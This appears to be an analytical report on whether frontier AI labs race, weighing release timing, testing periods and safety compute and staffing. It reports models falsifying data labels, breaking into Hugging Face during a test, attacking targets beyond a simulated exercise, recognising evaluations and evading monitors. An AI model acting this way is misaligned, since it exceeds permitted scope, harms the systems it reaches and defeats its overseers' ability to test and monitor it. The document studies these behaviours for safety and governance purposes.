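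The press treated the new model as a response to Google. 9to5Mac wrote that the code red would reportedly bring the next ChatGPT upgrade sooner than expected, and cited a report in The Verge that OpenAI planned to launch it on 9 December. *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini* (Keegan) cited a similar account from The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, two days after the date in The Verge. *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* (Bellan, 2025) added that some employees had reportedly asked for a later release to allow more time to improve the model.

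OpenAI executives denied that GPT-5.2 was an answer to Google's model, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, said that the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason it came that week. The main evidence for her claim, reported in Kahn's *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (2025), is OpenAI's statement that selected customers had been testing the model for "several weeks". This would mean that the model was complete before Altman wrote his memo.

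This is a good argument that OpenAI did not build GPT-5.2 in a panic, but a weaker one that it did not hurry the launch. A company can finish a model in November and still release it earlier than it had planned. If "several weeks" means three, the customers received the model around 20 November, after Gemini 3 had come out. The accounts of the episode do not give the release date OpenAI had planned before Gemini 3 came out, so outsiders cannot tell whether it moved the launch forward, or by how much.

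Other facts make the episode look less exceptional. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared 'Code Red' Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company's leaders had made the same declaration before when they wanted staff to concentrate on one goal. The four-week gap between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 was shorter than the three months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, but GPT-5.4 also came four weeks after GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026.

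There is strong evidence that Altman moved staff and computing power in response to Google, some evidence that competition affected the launch date, and none that OpenAI dropped a safety test. Some employees reportedly wanted more time to improve the model, which may have had nothing to do with safety. A cautious company that depends on subscriptions might also move staff to a product that was losing users. A likelihood ratio of about 1.5 in favour of racing seems reasonable, though this figure is a judgement.

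Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI launches new agentic coding model*, reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, minutes after Anthropic released its model. The Oxford e-Research Centre (2026) also describes the releases as minutes apart, and OODA Loop, a technology news site, wrote that OpenAI had timed its announcement to match Anthropic's. Chance is a poor explanation, because two companies picking moments at random in the same eight-hour day would launch within ten minutes of each other only about 4% of the time. That figure would be higher if both favoured the same hour.

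But a launch timed to the minute is very weak evidence of racing. The model has to be ready already, and moving the launch by a few minutes doesn't cut testing short. Both companies had booked advertisements for the Super Bowl that Sunday, so each had a reason to launch that week whatever the other did. The episode shows that both badly wanted attention, and perhaps that one knew the other's schedule.

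The gap in September 2026 may have had even less to do with a reaction. OpenAI priced Astra the same as Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, called it "clearly OpenAI's Fable competitor", but competing products need not have linked launch dates. Before Fable 5.1 was generally available, AInauten's *OpenAI Anticipates Public ChatGPT 6 Release Between Sept 3 to 10* relayed a rumour that gave the correct window for Astra's release. The rumour is weak evidence because it came from a gadget blog citing a YouTube channel, but it is consistent with OpenAI having chosen the date before Anthropic's launch.

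The better-supported change to Astra's schedule was a delay. The Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI had postponed the launch after a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is some evidence of caution, since Anthropic was already selling a competing model, but it is not strong. The incident was public and embarrassing, so a racing lab might also have waited for the criticism to die down.

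### What would make timing informative?

Labs can launch models close together for many reasons that involve no loss of caution. Labs that buy the same generation of chips may receive them at about the same time and finish their training runs close together. Conferences, holidays and large advertising campaigns make some weeks attractive to every lab. A lab may also hold a finished model for weeks and release it when it expects the most attention. Governments can change the date too. The Information reported that Altman told staff OpenAI was limiting the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the US government had asked it to. An outsider who compared only the public dates might have credited OpenAI with caution or suspected a technical problem.

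Launch order is also a poor guide to which lab reacted to the other. If Anthropic launches on a Tuesday and OpenAI on the Thursday, OpenAI may have hurried to catch up, or Anthropic may have heard about the Thursday launch and hurried to get in first.

Release timing is useful evidence of racing when a lab brings a date forward after a rival's move and also shortens the tests it had planned. Either change alone may have another explanation. A lab that launches early with all its tests complete may have stopped polishing the product, and one that shortens its tests but keeps its date may have automated them. If a lab does both and has no technical reason for the shorter tests, its conduct comes close to the definition of racing. The likelihood ratio would then be many times higher than for a launch date close to a rival's, which alone should barely change a reader's starting odds.

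To establish that a lab was reacting to its rivals, an outsider would need a dated record of the original release plan, the tests it included and the tests the lab actually ran. Labs rarely publish such plans, so most of the evidence has to come from employees, outside testers, court documents or leaked memos. This evidence is patchy, but it is also harder for a lab to stage. For example, OpenAI presumably didn't want reporters to learn that some of its staff had asked for more time on GPT-5.2.

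The number of days between a rival's launch and a lab's own is much easier to manipulate. A lab can wait a week to look calm, even if it cut its testing short. Or it can try to look first by announcing a limited preview on the day of the rival's launch and serving most customers later. A lab could also manipulate a published schedule by announcing a late date and then appearing to meet it comfortably.

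### Did releases slow after September 2026?

In September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to pace the frontier, and Altman agreed. If they meant fewer releases, the change should eventually appear in the dates. But the first sign was a shorter gap between releases. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's essay and only three weeks after Fable 5.1, whereas the nine launch days in Epoch's table for the year to June imply an average gap of about 40 days.

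One short gap is very weak evidence. Anthropic must have done most of the work on Opus 5.5 before Amodei published his essay, so the release could hardly have reflected a new policy. A new policy would also take time to affect later models. For example, Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run would not affect its releases until 2027.

The final months of 2026 are too short a period for launch counts to be very useful. At their pace in the year to June, OpenAI and Anthropic together would average between four and five launch days a quarter. Even if that pace hadn't changed, they would have two or fewer in about 15% of quarters. The number of launches that autumn would therefore be weak evidence of whether the labs had slowed down or ignored their own calls. A full year of launches would be more useful, particularly if the analyst decided in advance which releases to count.

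It is also unclear whether a cautious lab should release less often. OpenAI defends frequent releases as a safety measure, and The Decoder observed that the jumps between successive leading models have become smaller since GPT-4. If a lab released half as often but made each release twice as large an advance, its schedule would look calmer, but its technology would advance just as fast and outsiders would have fewer chances to examine it.

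## How long are models tested before release, and can the tests stop a release?

Pre-deployment tests are the safety tests that a lab, or an outside evaluator it has invited, runs on a model before customers can use it. A lab in a hurry has a reason to shorten them, since customers won't notice the difference on release day. Press reports usually give the length of testing as a single number, such as "six months" or "three days", but these numbers refer to several different things.

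### What "testing time" can mean

- The days between the final version and the release are the time anyone had to examine the model that customers would get. Labs rarely publish the date on which they stopped changing a model, so outsiders seldom know this number.
- The days of outside access are the time during which an evaluator could use the model before release. An evaluator with three weeks of access may spend only a few days on the tests.
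- Hours of expert work matter most for tests that people carry out by hand, such as a virologist questioning a model about laboratory methods.
- Computing power limits how many times testers can run the model, and how long each run can be.
- Depth of access determines what testers can see. Some get roughly what a customer gets. Others get the model without its safety filters, or a "helpful-only" version that the lab has not trained to refuse dangerous requests. Some can also read the chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers.
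- The tested version may differ from the released one. Labs often give evaluators a checkpoint, which is a version saved while training is still going on, and later training can change how the model behaves.

Suppose a lab gives an outside evaluator three weeks with an early checkpoint and one day with the final version. The lab can truthfully report three weeks of outside testing, while a critic who counts only the final version can truthfully report one day.

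### From six months to days

The best-known figures concern OpenAI, which tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in March 2023. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the company had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into one week. In April 2025 the Financial Times, which had spoken to eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, reported that testers now had only days. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the new model being tested was o3, and people involved said the tests were also less thorough and had too few resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quoted a current tester who thought this was a time for more caution.

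The Financial Times' sources also said that OpenAI shortened its tests to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. The newspaper's report is more useful than most evidence about testing because it allows a comparison of the same lab under light and heavy competition. OpenAI's tests grew shorter as models spent less time at the top of Epoch's index, which is how a racing lab would be expected to behave.

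The comparison exaggerates the change. The six months probably cover all of OpenAI's safety work on GPT-4 after training, while the "days" describe how long individual testers had with o3. GPT-4 was also OpenAI's first model at that level, and staff had to invent many of the tests. A cautious lab would reuse those tests on later models and finish sooner.

OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient by automating it. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, told the Financial Times that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A former technical employee said that OpenAI was testing checkpoints instead of finished models and called this bad practice. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released.

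Another complaint was that OpenAI had apparently stopped running some tests. The company had promised to assess the potential for misuse by fine-tuning its models, or training them further on specialised material, to see how dangerous someone could make them. The Financial Times reported that it had done this only with older, less capable models. A year later, OpenAI confirmed in a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, that it had not fine-tuned GPT-5.5 in this way. It considered tests of a helpful-only version sufficient for a model whose weights it does not release, and it had run the fine-tuning tests on gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download. The distinction is sensible, since outsiders can retrain gpt-oss however they like, but it means that OpenAI dropped the slower test for its most capable products.

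### Testing periods in 2026

Evaluators described similar pressure in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026. Some said labs now gave them days instead of weeks. They often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and the lab capped requests, so they ran out before they could finish large tests. Axios did not name the labs. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thought evaluators got short windows and limited access because companies grant access voluntarily and evaluators have to "stay on their good side".

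The most systematic figures come from a survey in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026. Five companies answered, including Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). The institute called an internal deployment "broad" if many teams could use the model for normal work.

| Company and model assessed | Longest access for any outside evaluator | When outside tests finished | Did the company release the version it tested last? |
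|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | More than 2 weeks, up to 3 | After broad internal deployment | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | More than 2 weeks, up to 3 | Not stated | No, it made very minor changes |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Not stated | Before broad internal deployment | Yes |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No outside tests | No outside tests | Yes |

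OpenAI's answer to the last question is unclear because the published survey prints Google's explanation about Gemini under OpenAI's name too, apparently by mistake.

These figures do not contradict the testers who spoke to Axios. The institute asked labs to report the *longest* access that any evaluator had, so a lab that gave one organisation three weeks and five others three days could correctly answer "more than two weeks". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days with the model, which was released in September.

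In the previous round of the survey, reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI gave the same range for GPT-5 as it later gave for GPT-5.5. Google's longest period was more than three weeks and up to five for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it fell at least slightly for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Competition is one possible reason. Another is that Google did not consider 3.1 Pro a new flagship under its safety framework, and a smaller update may need less testing.

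A long testing period is weak evidence of caution when the lab itself reports it. xAI reported the longest period in that round, more than five weeks. It also said that evaluators had received a helpful-only version of Grok 4 and had finished before broad internal deployment. On these three measures, xAI looked like the most careful of the large American labs. But it did not name the evaluators, so nobody could ask them to confirm this, and the institute's 2026 reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at the company.

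Anthropic discloses the length of fewer testing periods, but at least one was also short. The Future of Life Institute reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, got access to an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025. Anthropic released the model a week later.

Testers may also learn more in a week with one lab's model than with another's if they can read its reasoning. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in a simulated AI lab. The researchers could read the full chain of thought of Anthropic's three models, but not of GPT-5. If a model does a task badly, its reasoning may show whether it did so on purpose, and without the reasoning a tester may need many more runs to find out. OpenAI has since told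 the Future of Life Institute that evaluators who need the chain of thought can have it.

Sometimes the evaluator is short of time. OpenAI offered METR early access to GPT-5.5, but METR chose not to evaluate the model directly. According to OpenAI's survey answer, METR had limited capacity and preferred to work on a longer pilot project with the company. An outsider who saw only that METR hadn't evaluated the model might have blamed OpenAI.

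### Can automated tests do more in less time?

OpenAI's reply about automation is partly right, because some dangerous behaviour is so rare that only a very large number of runs will reveal it. In one of Apollo's tests of Astra, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. At that rate, a tester who ran the test 100 times would have an 84% chance of missing the behaviour. With 1,000 runs that chance falls to 18%, and with 10,000 it is practically zero. Automated tests can produce thousands of runs in a day or two, while a person testing the model by hand could work for a month and find nothing. Because detection depends on the number of runs, a cap on requests can do more harm than an early deadline.

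Automation helps much less with tests that involve people. In a human uplift trial, researchers give an AI model to some participants but not others, then compare how well the two groups do a risky task, such as planning laboratory work with a virus. These trials take time no matter how many computers a lab has, and labs now report few of them. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic had run them for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7, and that OpenAI had mentioned none since its GPT-5 system card.

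A lab can partly make up for a missing trial by assuming the model is dangerous. OpenAI treats Astra as highly capable in biology and applies the matching safeguards as a precaution, although it says further laboratory studies might change that conclusion. If a lab already has the strictest relevant safeguards in place, waiting for the trial would add little safety. The missing trial matters more when a lab uses the lack of evidence to justify weaker safeguards.

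Running a test more often doesn't help if the test is too easy for the model. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of how well models can exploit known flaws in browser software, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. Evaluators then need harder tests, which are slow and expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that for a responsible version of one such test, his team would have to buy unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

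Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well because it has worked out that it is being tested, even 10,000 good results may be weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Evaluators have to design more realistic situations and run follow-up experiments to find out whether the awareness changes the model's behaviour. People must do much of this work, and they cannot plan it fully until they have seen how the new model reacts to the first round of tests.

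Automation is therefore a good explanation for finishing a fixed set of tests sooner, but a poor one for giving outsiders only a few days with a model that behaves in unfamiliar ways.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

Astra, which OpenAI released after its training pause, was the first model the company had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity capability under its safety framework. There was also reason to worry about how such models would behave, because in July OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during a safety test without any human telling them to.

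Apollo had three days to test a near-final version of Astra in six simulated settings, and on two of those days it could run the model in large volumes and read the chain of thought. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs. But Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that, with so much evaluation awareness and so little time, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment.

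The UK AI Security Institute built a new test based on recent real incidents. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated network and recorded whether the model attacked targets outside the exercise. Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the network might be simulated. When OpenAI released the model, the institute was still studying whether this affected Astra's behaviour. In a separate test, the institute found no case in which Astra sabotaged safety research.

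The British institute also examined monitorability, meaning how well people or other AI systems can detect a model's misbehaviour. It found that Astra had abilities that could help it avoid detection. But it did not complete its tests of Astra carrying out longer tasks as an agent, and it said limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. It made no claim about how monitorable the model was overall.

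OpenAI had run its own test of whether a model stays within its authorised scope, and reported in its launch announcement that Astra never went beyond the permitted target, while Sol had done so 48% of the time. The British test examined a similar question, with a less reassuring result. The set-ups differed, so neither result disproves the other, but the gap shows why it matters that somebody other than the lab designs some of the tests. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

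OpenAI was open about much of the bad news. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, states that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. The company pointed out that most of the worrying results came from tests in which researchers had told the model to avoid detection. It also extended its automated monitoring to every external use in which Astra operates tools, and said this takes a significant amount of computing power.

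The main argument for release was that Astra behaved better than Sol. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with each model. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra's reasoning showed more evaluation awareness here too, but the difference in flags remained after OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model mentioned being in a test. OpenAI wrote that its alignment results made it "confident in still deploying this model to the wider public".

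Replacing Sol with a better-behaved model could make customers safer if they would otherwise have kept using Sol. But Astra is also more capable and harder to monitor, so one serious failure could do more damage and go unnoticed for longer. Comparing Astra with the previous model also doesn't establish how much misbehaviour is too much. OpenAI has said it will not accept a further loss of monitorability beyond some limit unless it has new ways to demonstrate alignment, and has promised more detail.

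Critics thought OpenAI had claimed too much. The LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* cites the British results as strong evidence of misalignment. It also argues that OpenAI may have trained away particular symptoms, since milder flags were almost as common as before. The system card's figures do not support the claim about milder flags, which Astra received on 13.6% of tasks and Sol on 19.5%. Another post, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, argues more convincingly that tests of everyday tasks cannot justify broad claims about a model's alignment, and it accuses Anthropic of the same mistake.

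OpenAI released Astra, a model with Critical hacking abilities, when one outside evaluator of its alignment had found its own evidence insufficient and another had not finished. 80,000 Hours claimed that the testers couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, which is broader than what the evaluators concluded. Apollo said its results were weak evidence about alignment, which is one part of safety. The UK AI Security Institute reported definite findings, some of them bad, and left one question open. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, measured Astra's abilities in biology and reported scores.

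Anthropic has also released a model after an inconclusive test. Apollo tested Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026 and found no serious misalignment but a great deal of evaluation awareness, according to a statement quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*. Apollo therefore thought it could learn little more without substantial further experiments. The case for waiting was weaker than with Astra because Opus 4.6 was less dangerous.

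Apollo's reference to further experiments suggests that more time might have helped with both models. For OpenAI, waiting a few more weeks would have meant leaving the market to Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.1. A cautious lab would have been more likely to accept that, but it might also have decided that it would learn more from monitoring real use than from another month of tests that the model could recognise as tests. The release perhaps doubles the odds that OpenAI was racing, though the increase should be smaller for readers who doubt that Apollo would have learned much from extra weeks.

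### Who can stop the launch?

When a trial of a new drug is inconclusive, the regulator normally doesn't approve the drug, because the burden of proof is on the company. When tests of Astra and Opus 4.6 were inconclusive, the developers decided whether to release the models, and both did. Under these conditions, an outside test can stop a release only if it finds something bad enough to change the lab's mind.

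The lab's safety staff may not be able to stop a release either. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. The institute could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment without executives' agreement. Outside evaluators also can't easily take their concerns to the public before a release. OpenAI told the institute that evaluators need its approval to publish pre-release results, and that it decides what goes into the system card. However, METR did publish a report on an earlier OpenAI model and said that the company's review had not changed the report's conclusions.

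Even a test that stops a public release may come too late to prevent harm inside the lab. Many of OpenAI's teams were already using GPT-5.5 when outside evaluators finished testing it. If the model had been prone to sabotage, it could have damaged the company's research or code before the evaluators reported. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, argued after the Hugging Face breach that public release is no longer the important barrier, since a misaligned model can do harm during training or internal tests. Axios reported that, for this reason, some evaluators want outside tests during training.

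That summer, OpenAI began requiring each Astra model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it. A model that passes then goes through a period of restricted access before it becomes widely available as a coding agent. OpenAI also paused internal work that did not meet the new rules. A racing lab might have done the same after such a public failure, partly to avoid another one. But the new rule slows OpenAI's own research, so it is better evidence of caution than a longer test before a public launch. The evidence would be stronger if an outsider ran the evaluation or confirmed that it had blocked a model.

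The disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois also require large developers, by the time they deploy a new frontier model, to summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved. The European Union's code of practice goes further and commits its signatories to give qualified evaluators adequate access, information and time, except when a model is comparably safe or no evaluator is available.

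A disclosure useful to outsiders would list when each evaluator got access, which version it tested, what limits applied to its queries, and when the lab finished changing the model. It would also record whether any evaluator asked for more time and how the lab responded. A short testing period is only weak evidence of racing, because the evaluator may have been busy or the update minor. If a lab refused a specific request for two more weeks shortly after a rival's launch, that would be much stronger evidence. A lab that delayed its launch to grant such a request would be giving up sales for a test result it could not predict, which few racing labs would do.

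## What share of compute and staff goes to safety work?

The way a lab divides its staff and computing power, or compute, is evidence of its priorities over a whole year, whereas pre-deployment tests concern one model at a time. Chips and experienced researchers are scarce, and a lab could use nearly all of them to build its next model sooner, so assigning any to safety work delays that model somewhat. The measure is the compute or staff used for safety work divided by the lab's total. But labs seldom disclose either number, and they can define both loosely.

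### How one lab can truthfully report 1% or 30%

The share of compute and staff that goes to safety depends on which work counts as safety. A narrow definition includes only alignment research. A broader one can add tests for dangerous abilities, filters that block misuse, monitoring of the lab's AI agents, computer security, and even repairs that keep the product from crashing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) treats sandboxing (running a model inside an isolated computer system), security, monitoring and alignment as layers of a single defence. This is sensible engineering, because one layer may catch what another misses. But a lab that counted the compute and staff for every layer would report a far larger share than one that counted only alignment research.

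Safety's share of compute can be measured against all of a lab's compute, including what it uses to answer customers' requests. It can also be measured against only the compute for research and training, or only the compute that trains new models.

Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and uses 50 to serve customers, 30 to do research and 20 to train new models. One unit of the research compute goes to alignment. Another five units, spread across the company, go to dangerous-capability tests, monitoring and misuse filters.

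| What counts as safety | Compared with all compute (100 units) | Compared with research and training (50 units) | Compared with training alone (20 units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research (1 unit) | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Alignment research, tests, monitoring and filters (6 units) | 6% | 12% | 30% |

All six figures are correct. Some are not strictly shares, because their totals exclude some of the safety work, but the lab could still truthfully say that its safety compute equals 30% of its training compute.

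Labs can also use the word "research" too broadly. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that long-term, foundational research took up most of the company's compute, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). Ten current and former employees told the same reporters that OpenAI was moving resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Both accounts could be true if Chen's category includes research on future language models.

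### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by that date, to be used over four years. Few labs have made such a specific numerical promise about safety.

Fortune (2024) reported the following May that OpenAI had not kept the promise. According to its sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team that its requests for compute had been declined, and other executives, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, helped make the decisions. The team published some research, such as a December 2023 paper on getting a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said that the shortage of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.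 Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the team's share would have shrunk quickly, because the promise covered a fixed amount of compute. If the company's total compute grows 2.5-fold each year, a 20% share falls to 8% after one year, 3.2% after two, and about 1.3% after three. The three-year figure is 2.5% if compute doubles each year and 0.7% if it triples. To keep a 20% share for three years at 2.5-fold annual growth, the team would have needed almost 16 times its original allocation.

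The wording also leaves unclear how much OpenAI promised. The team might have expected a fifth of the 2023 chips for the whole four years, or a fifth of one year's computing spread over four years. The second reading would give it only 5% of the 2023 level each year, and about 0.3% of the total after three years of growth. The promise would be more generous if "secured" covered chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. Many people who read about the pledge probably misremembered it as a promise to spend a fifth of OpenAI's compute on safety.

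Growth also made the promise easier to keep. If OpenAI's compute grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, the fixed amount it had promised would have been about 9% of its total by May 2024, and that share would have kept falling each month. The company reportedly still turned down the team's requests for compute.

A shortage of chips is the best innocent explanation for refusing the safety team's requests. OpenAI's researchers have to apply to senior executives for computing credits, and The Irish Times found that, by early 2026, those who did not work on language models often got too little or nothing. The teams behind OpenAI's image and video generators also felt neglected. So a refusal does not prove hostility to safety. But unlike those teams, the safety team had been publicly promised a fixed amount, and a cautious lab would have tried to keep that promise first when chips ran short. The episode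 perhaps triples the odds that OpenAI was racing in 2024. It is weaker evidence about the company in 2026, since McGrew and Murati have both left.

OpenAI's safety staff shrank in the same period. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained. This is one former employee's estimate and depends on whom he counted, but it compares the size of one group at two times, so it is useful even without the company's total headcount.

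### What OpenAI moved after the Hugging Face breach

Chen told MIT Technology Review in September 2026 that OpenAI had shifted 5% to 10% of its computing resources from training to safety work, including monitoring, according to a summary of the interview in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier.

Chen gives the change in safety compute but not the amount before the change, and he doesn't clearly state what total the percentage is based on. If safety work had 2% of all compute and gained 5 to 10 percentage points, it now has 7% to 12%. But if Chen meant 5% to 10% of training compute, and training uses a quarter of all compute, safety work gained only 1.25 to 2.5 percentage points.

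How much speed OpenAI gave up also depends on the missing total. Assuming again that compute grows 2.5 times a year, a lab that gives up 5% to 10% of its training compute falls about three to six weeks behind its earlier path. If Chen instead meant 5% to 10% of *all* compute, and training had been using a quarter of it, training lost 20% to 40% of its compute, which would set the lab back three to seven months. A delay of a few weeks would hardly change OpenAI's position, but with a delay of half a year it might lose the lead. Chen also said that OpenAI would not take itself far off the frontier, which fits the shorter delay better.

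Monitoring alone could account for the whole shift. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a new system for monitoring OpenAI's riskiest work adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers. If that work uses between a quarter and half of OpenAI's compute, monitoring it would take between 5% and 10% of the total. That would match Chen's range even if compute for alignment research had not increased.

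This kind of monitoring uses a lot of compute because a second AI system has to read what the first one does. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the monitor for its internal coding agents is a frontier-class model running at its highest reasoning setting, and that it reads each conversation in full. This is a real precaution, and OpenAI has said it will not bill customers for the new system. But the compute needed grows with the amount of work to monitor. A lab that runs twice as many agents needs roughly twice as much monitoring, so its safety compute can double while its alignment research does not grow.

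OpenAI could probably give better figures than Chen did. After early results suggested in August that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, the company moved the model into more secure systems. It later analysed how the allocation of its GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, had changed. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the allocation to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% within a week. The allocation to other model classes rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class work had been using about a quarter of the GPUs analysed, and that the total allocation fell by only about 2%.

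The restriction slowed work on Astra, but most of the chips went to other models. Some of that work may have been safety research, since the analysis sorts GPUs by model and not by purpose. Sorting by purpose is harder because one experiment can serve both safety and capability. Still, a company that can track its chips this closely could publish at least a rough estimate of the share that goes to alignment.

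### Anthropic's transfers

In August 2026, Anthropic said it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. To judge the size of this move, an outsider would need to know how many engineers Anthropic has, how many already did such work, and how the 150 were divided among the three areas. Reliability work mostly keeps the service running as customers expect, which any company would pay for. The transfer is therefore very weak evidence of caution unless most of the engineers went to security.

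The transfers that Amodei announced in November, along with a six-week delay in training, are more informative. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) teams. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. These transfers therefore take people directly from the work that would keep Anthropic ahead. Few of them are likely to be the product engineers who moved in August.

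Outsiders do not know the size of Anthropic's technical staff or how many of them worked on safety before the transfers. If about 150 people moved, that would be 15% of a technical staff of 1,000, but only 5% of a staff of 3,000. The company's filings as a listed business may help outsiders estimate the total, but probably not the number who do safety work. Outsiders also do not know how long the transfers will last, or whether Anthropic will hire replacements for the teams that lost people. It could easily afford to after its share offering, although experienced technical leaders are hard to replace at any salary.

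How the transferred staff are divided among the four areas matters too, because security helps a company whether or not it is cautious. Mathur reports that Anthropic has built restricted computing clusters that make it harder for hackers to steal its model weights and underlying technology, and that it plans to move more research into similar systems to protect its algorithmic secrets. This is safety work, because thieves could use a dangerous model without any safeguards. But it also keeps Anthropic's methods from its competitors, which a racing lab would want just as much. The transfers might shift the odds towards caution by two to one if most of the staff went to alignment and monitoring, but should shift them much less if most went to security.

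### Who publishes a headcount?

In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies how many full-time technical staff worked in teams devoted mainly to AI safety research. The institute designed the question well, telling companies to count each person once, under that person's main team, and to separate immediate product safety from research on longer-term problems.

Only Z.ai said how many people work on safety. It reported "10+" in a safety centre that works on product safety, including filters and preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions). OpenAI named the heads of two safety groups and listed eight subteams and projects, from interpretability to dangerous-capability tests. Anthropic named four teams and said there were more, and Meta also named its teams. The published survey appears to have no answer from Google DeepMind.

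A long list of teams is poor evidence of a large effort, since eight names could cover 20 people or 400. An exact number doesn't show that a lab is careful either. Z.ai, the only company to give one, got a D- in the same index, well below OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which didn't. A company may also have innocent reasons for not answering, such as keeping rivals from learning where its researchers work and hiring them away. That is a better reason to withhold team names than a total, but because all three companies withheld the total, the omission is of little use in comparing them.

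Outsiders can estimate the share from scattered remarks, but the figures are rarely comparable. A description of an interview with Chen on the Core Memory Podcast's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) calls OpenAI's research arm a "500-person lab". Dividing Kokotajlo's 16 people by 500 gives about 3%. But the two numbers are more than a year apart, come from different people, and may not cover the same part of the company, so the result could be several times too high or too low.

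Counting published papers is easier, but it tends to overstate safety's share of a lab's work. A lab loses little by publishing safety research and may improve its reputation. Publishing research on making models more capable helps competitors, so the lab has a reason to keep it secret. The count can also rise without any more research. OpenAI told the institute that it had begun to share safety work in progress more quickly, partly through an Alignment Blog that it launched in December 2025. A comparison of publication counts before and after that month would show an increase even if the team had not grown.

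Spending figures can mislead in a similar way. When the institute asked OpenAI about its plan for keeping AGI safe, the company answered partly by citing a $25 billion commitment by the OpenAI Foundation, its non-profit arm. The money is for health and curing disease, and for "AI resilience", which includes independent testing and safety research. But a foundation's grants are not part of the company's research budget, so they do not show how the company chooses between safety and speed.

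Headcounts are also becoming less meaningful as AI agents do more of the research. OpenAI's list of projects includes automating alignment research. If a safety team and a capability team each have 50 people, but the capability team can run ten times as many agents, far more work goes into capabilities even though the headcounts are equal. Compute will then be a better measure than headcount.

### Would a racing lab spend less on safety?

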